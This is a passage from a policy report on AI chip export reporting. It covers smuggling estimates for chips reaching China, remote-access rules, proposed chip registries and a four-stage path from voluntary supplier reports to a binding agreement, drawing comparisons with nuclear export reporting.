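National customs data already show a large mismatch. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. The gap is suggestive, but China may record where a server was built and Malaysia where it was first sent, so a server that went through Singapore could appear in one country's figures and not the other's. Serial numbers would distinguish smuggling from such differences in recording. In this case the buyer's country has the fuller record, because reselling restricted chips is not illegal inside China and an importer there has less reason to hide them from customs.

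### Chips at home and chips for rent

Export reports omit chips that never leave the country where they were made, just as the 1974 letters omitted nuclear material that never left its country of origin. Coverage of other chips depends on which countries report. Epoch's analysis of customs records suggests that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. If the United States alone reported its companies' sales abroad, most of the world's AI computing power would be missing. Reports from Taiwan would cover much of the American share, because those chips enter the United States as imports. No country's export reports would include the chips that Huawei has made in China for Chinese data centers.

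Remote access is a harder problem because a report can be accurate in every field and still mislead readers about who uses the chips. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there, and planned to take the models home. The chips stayed in Malaysia, where an export report would have listed them.

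WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity was not an export. But under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, so the 10,000 chips in State B would be about 13 times the threshold. A data center that later starts serving such a customer also needs permission, even though no chips move.

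BIS will therefore learn about some large rentals, but a chip export report could not easily include them. The exporter reports once, at the time of sale, but the data center's customers may change every month. Many operators rent out only the building and power, and may know little about who ultimately uses the machines. A customer that stays below the threshold in each of several unconnected data centers would not need a licence.

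### How many chips are smuggled

*Diversion and resale*, which Epoch published in April 2026, has the most recent full estimate of chips smuggled into China. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. The first method starts with chips leaving legitimate trade. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine tenths of them in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion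 and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers that journalists have found in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle their own. Its median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is the least certain number. Epoch's range is 10 to 80 per cent, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10 per cent as at 80. Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Epoch's black-market method borrows from that work, and so does an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through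 2025 by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Trade records capture only a small part of this. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, could count only shipments whose paperwork named the chips. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5 per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case.

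Export reports would have helped most against the largest smuggling schemes. According to the Supermicro indictment, the company that ordered the servers lacked the capacity to store or use them. A quarterly report would have shown billions of dollars' worth of chips going to an address with no suitable data center, the same kind of clue as rotor tubes going to a country with no enrichment plant. Such a report would have been less useful against a smuggler who buys a few dozen chips at a time from an honest reseller.

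### Proposals for chip registries

Recent proposals mostly ask for more than a list of exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to the sample report. It proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry, and that every advanced chip have a unique digital or physical identifier. At a minimum, the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Two of these make or sell most of the chips and the other four are among the largest buyers, so the registry would receive reports from both buyer and seller for many sales. It would also cover domestic sales. The smaller buyers that smugglers tend to use would be missing until resellers joined. Random audits would come in a later phase.

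*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with much stricter terms. Governments would have 120 days to find their large groups of AI chips, list them and move them into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. They would then give an international body at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. Both the sending and receiving governments would work with that body on the route and delivery. The inventory would include the millions of chips that companies installed before any reporting began, which export reports cannot cover.

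Neither registry would record what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible checks, considers a separate register in which data center operators would log the size of each large computing job and whether it trains or runs a model. This would address remote access more directly than any export report. But the survey rates the simplest version as weak, because an operator could probably falsify it or split one large training run into several jobs that look small. A more detailed register would keep a transcript of the training itself, which would require companies to reveal far more about their work than a server's model number and address.

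## Whether voluntary chip reporting could become binding

A few supplier governments could begin exchanging figures on AI chip exports without a treaty, because most of the trade passes through a handful of companies and the United States already collects many of the numbers. Making those reports mandatory would be harder than it was for nuclear equipment, because no agency is set up to receive them and buyers have no duty to confirm what arrived. The United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI computing power, would also have to disclose some of what they hold. The AI dialogue they announced in September 2026 has so far dealt with other subjects. For the next few years, voluntary reports would probably be most useful for improving national licensing.

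### The case for starting with volunteers

Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on only one to three companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Reports from three or four governments could therefore cover most new chips. Buyers of leading AI chips have few other countries to buy from, whereas A. Q. Khan's dealers could buy centrifuge parts in countries that had no duty to report them.

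The governments also have a working definition of the goods, since American export rules already rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). And they could start reporting soon. The IAEA's Board endorsed the voluntary scheme 13 months after seeing the Secretariat's first plan, whereas the Additional Protocol took another four years.

Early reports would also save work later. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the third to fail first as violations require less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. If governments track every new chip, inspectors need to search for undeclared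 chips only once, when the agreement begins.

If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and a treaty takes effect at the start of 2030, complete reports starting in 2027 would cover seven eighths of the total by then, and those starting in 2029 would cover half. Negotiators would probably want these records, because seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

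### Buyers with no duty to report

An export report is most useful when someone can compare it with an import record. Most countries that imported uranium already had to report those imports, but no treaty requires countries that buy AI chips to keep import records.

A report from only one side of a sale can still show thousands of chips going to a company with no data center. Suppliers can also demand information from buyers. According to Katten, if a data center refuses to describe its checks on customers, the American rule of November 2026 presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A buyer that stays silent may therefore lose its supply. Buyers' answers give the exporter a second record, but a government sees it only if it asks the exporter.

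Malaysia may become the first large buyer to keep an official record of chip imports. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs imported. Only 55 of the country's 117 approved projects had opened by November, according to The Vanguard USA, so a law passed in 2027 could record many chips as they arrive. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that American authorities "can always check with the government for us to confirm". This is similar to the Additional Protocol's rule that importing states confirm a sale when the IAEA asks, but Malaysia can confirm little for now because it does not yet have a list of importers.

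### Disclosing American and Chinese capacity

The nuclear-weapon states' letters did not cover trade among those states. This mattered little to the IAEA because it was not trying to limit their stocks. The same exemption would make a chip reporting scheme ineffective, because reports that left out the United States and China would cover only about 18 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

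The United States would lose fairly little secrecy. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that public sources are enough to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Beijing would learn little from a national total that it could not already estimate.

American exporters also have to count some of these chips already. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, made some sales to China possible. One condition limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the amount shipped for use in the United States, so checking compliance requires figures for both markets. If Nvidia delivers 400,000 H200s to American users, it can send at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

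China would give up more by reporting. Epoch could attribute only 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China, and it did not name their owners. An honest Chinese total would also include smuggled chips, so American officials could use it to work out how well their controls were working. Beijing seems to have little reason to volunteer that information.

### Company secrets and a changing list

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies to volunteer data on their stocks, orders and main customers, and warned that it could compel them if too few replied. TSMC answered by the November deadline but said it had disclosed nothing about specific customers. Companies will evidently report to a government under pressure, but they are likely to withhold the customer names that would be most useful for tracing a lost shipment.

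Reporting only national totals would not fully solve the problem, because one company dominates the market. A figure for American exports of AI chips to Malaysia would be close to Nvidia's own sales there. Buyers also have information to protect. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst who says most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysia wants the importers' names partly for a public registry, according to The Straits Times. A company willing to report confidentially might well refuse to appear in a public registry, so the confidentiality rules would have to be settled before detailed reporting began.

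The definition of an AI chip also goes out of date. The first American controls, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold the slower version, the A800, in China. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the speed criterion. An international committee would probably have taken longer, and governments have not amended the nuclear list in Annex II since 1997.

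A reporting scheme can use a cruder definition than an export control can, because including too many chips leads to extra paperwork rather than lost sales. For example, governments could report every data-center chip above a quarter of the American export-control threshold, and keep that reporting threshold fixed while the controls above it changed. For later revisions, they could borrow the American idea from 1993 that a change takes effect unless a participant objects.

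### What each supplier would gain

| Supplier | What it could report | Reason to volunteer | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sales by Nvidia, AMD and other designers | Buyers' governments could help enforce its controls | Its president opposes international regulation of AI |
| Taiwan | Finished chips and servers leaving the island | It depends on American support and trust | TSMC and the server makers guard their customers' secrets |
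| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Its chip makers need American goodwill for their factories in China | Those factories also need Chinese goodwill |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | The work is small, and ASML already publishes sales by region | It exports machines, so it would learn little about AI chips |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | It shares American concern about China | China is a large customer for its equipment |
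| China | Chips and servers sold abroad | It could present itself as a responsible supplier | It would reveal capacity and gain no new supply |

In 2024, Belfield wrote that Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperated on export controls because of their alliances with the United States and a shared concern about Chinese capabilities. Those motives have probably weakened a little. It is awkward for the United States to ask allies for confidential data to keep chips from China while it licenses H200s for Chinese buyers. A neutral report of which chips went where would be easier to defend, because it would not depend on which sales the United States currently allows.

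Taiwan has the most to contribute, since most finished chips leave from there. It also has a commercial reason to look trustworthy, which is to keep its chip designers eligible for authorised status under the November rule. Under that rule, factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers based in Taiwan and in certain countries favoured by American export rules can qualify as authorised, while those based in Israel cannot.

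South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan mostly sell inputs for chips or the machines that make them. Reports on memory would be the most useful, because officials could compare them with the number of chips leaving the packaging plants. Reports on lithography machines would mainly help show where a new chip industry might appear. Annex II similarly covers equipment for making nuclear material. All three countries would risk retaliation from Beijing for a modest benefit. Beijing could, for instance, restrict minerals that their factories need. They are more likely to join a scheme that the United States and Taiwan have already started than to start one themselves.

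China exports few advanced AI chips, so at first it would have little to report. That could change if Huawei sells more abroad. China might then want to be seen following other suppliers' practice, as it did in 1991 when it promised to report its nuclear exports. At that time, however, China was about to join a treaty meant for nearly all countries, whereas the existing chip controls are aimed mainly at China.

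### American and Chinese diplomacy in late 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

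US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not mention counting chips when he described the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss keeping humans in command of the technology, and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

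Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips and remote access. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

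Xi and Trump differ openly about international oversight of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. They may differ less in practice than in their speeches, because Xi did not offer to let anyone count Chinese chips.

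Washington's policy on selling to China is also unsettled. Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The two governments might therefore one day bargain over access to chips, with reporting as one of the conditions. They have little time to do so in the near term. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant quoted there, thinks farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

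A scheme that needs both the United States and China from the start would have to wait. A scheme among suppliers would not need China's agreement, and the United States could take part by sharing data it already collects under its own law, without accepting anyone else's rules.

### Who would receive the reports

When the nuclear-weapon states wrote their letters, the IAEA had existed for 17 years and could check the letters using its inspectors and other states' declarations. There is no obvious body to receive chip reports.

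*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a technical body similar to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar members already send one another totals for some sensitive exports twice a year, so reporting chip exports would be familiar to them. The proposal also calls for surprise audits of chip production and sales, but neither group carries out inspections. Wassenaar's other drawbacks are that Taiwan, China, Malaysia and Singapore are not members, Russia is a member, and decisions require consensus.

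Belfield proposes eventually creating an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Reports would then go to a permanent body with its own experts, but governments would need years to found it, and Trump's remarks suggest that his administration would not join.

Taiwan's status complicates any official body, because China keeps Taiwan out of most of them. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) does include both, along with the United States, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia, but it works by consensus, so China could block a project it disliked. The IAEA is a more encouraging precedent, because it has kept applying safeguards in Taiwan even though Taiwan lost its membership in 1971.

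A private auditor might be easier to agree on. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look at checks that could be ready in about a year, and suggest that the Commerce Department, exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry them out. They think the same checks could later help monitor an international agreement. If sellers and buyers both sent chip serial numbers to an auditor, it could compare them and tell governments only about mismatches.

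For a first scheme, the best body to receive the reports is probably a small office that the supplier governments fund jointly. Auditors would handle the company data, and Taiwan would take part through its export-control agency. The office would lack the IAEA's authority, and buyers might see it as a suppliers' club, as Mexico saw the groups behind the nuclear lists.

### A path in four stages

In the first stage, the United States and Taiwan would report quarterly totals of the AI chips sent to each country and their combined processing performance, and South Korea would report its total memory exports. They would need a common threshold and a rule against adding the American and Taiwanese figures together, because many of the same chips would appear in both. Suppose the American reports showed chips with 3 billion TPP going to Malaysia in one year, while data centers there declared 2.4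 billion. The difference would equal about 38,000 H100s. Officials would know there was a discrepancy, but they couldn't tell from the totals which company to ask about it.

This stage could stall if governments decided that totals were enough. It could also attract too few participants, as the nuclear scheme did in 1993, but the number of participants matters less for chips because two governments could cover most of the trade.

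In the second stage, the same governments would send shipment details, including serial numbers, to a recipient they trusted. They would have to agree on who could see the files, how long the recipient would keep them and what would happen after a leak. A single file showing where the world's AI chips are would be an obvious target for hackers and spies. The companies would probably resist this stage most, and the US government might decide that sending details to any foreign body amounted to the oversight that Trump rejects. If so, governments could still answer one another's requests about particular shipments. Malaysia's request for a list of importers would be a good place to start.

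Buyers' governments would join in the third stage. They would need a law like the one Malaysia is planning, and a reason to pass it. Suppliers could give them a reason by offering quicker licences to countries that keep good import records and share them. Malaysia and the other four countries singled out in the November rule would have the most to gain, and the United Arab Emirates faces similar requirements. A country also has its own reason to find out who is using its electricity for chips that soon leave again.

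The obstacles are already visible in Malaysia, where the bill still needs the government's approval. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said he will not accept conditions that stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. He might accept reporting on its own, but not as part of a package that excludes Chinese firms.

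A binding duty would be the fourth stage. The text would have to specify who reports, how the threshold changes, who may check the figures and what happens after a false report. Governments would also need a reason to accept the duty. Belfield proposes that members sell the most advanced chips only to countries that meet agreed safety standards. A country could not avoid this rule for long by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon goes out of date. Belfield admits that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement as another treaty that divides countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not.

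China would be the hardest country to bring in. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer it a path to fewer restrictions, since current controls shut it out. But American sales policy has since loosened and tightened again, and Beijing might reasonably doubt that a future administration would honor the agreement. The United States would also have trouble joining, because a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. If this stage stalled, the earlier ones could continue, as the 1974 promises on nuclear material did for decades.

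### Licensing alone, or a treaty first

National licensing already works without anyone else's consent. The November rule took effect three days after its release, applies to many chips made abroad, and carries penalties for companies that break it. No voluntary scheme could match that. Licensing also produces data, because exporters must file applications and monthly reports.

But the data stay in Washington, so officials in Malaysia cannot use them. American rules also change between administrations, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. A record that other governments also kept would survive such changes better. Licensing provides no data on chips that do not depend on American technology, although supplier reports would miss most of those too.

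The case for negotiating a binding agreement from the start is that volunteers will mostly report the sales that worry nobody. A treaty could oblige buyers to report and require countries to declare the chips they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and proposes recording who has custody of each chip and overseeing the destruction of chips. A government that thinks AI could become extremely dangerous within a few years may reasonably consider four voluntary stages too slow.

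But neither Washington nor Beijing is currently offering to negotiate such a treaty, so waiting for one means collecting no data. Voluntary reporting could do some harm if governments used it as a reason to refuse stricter rules. They could reduce that risk by setting a date, perhaps two years after the first reports, to publish who had reported and how many chips were unaccounted for. If a serious AI incident then made governments willing to accept a binding duty, as Iraq's secret programme did for nuclear equipment, they would already have a tested definition and several years of figures.
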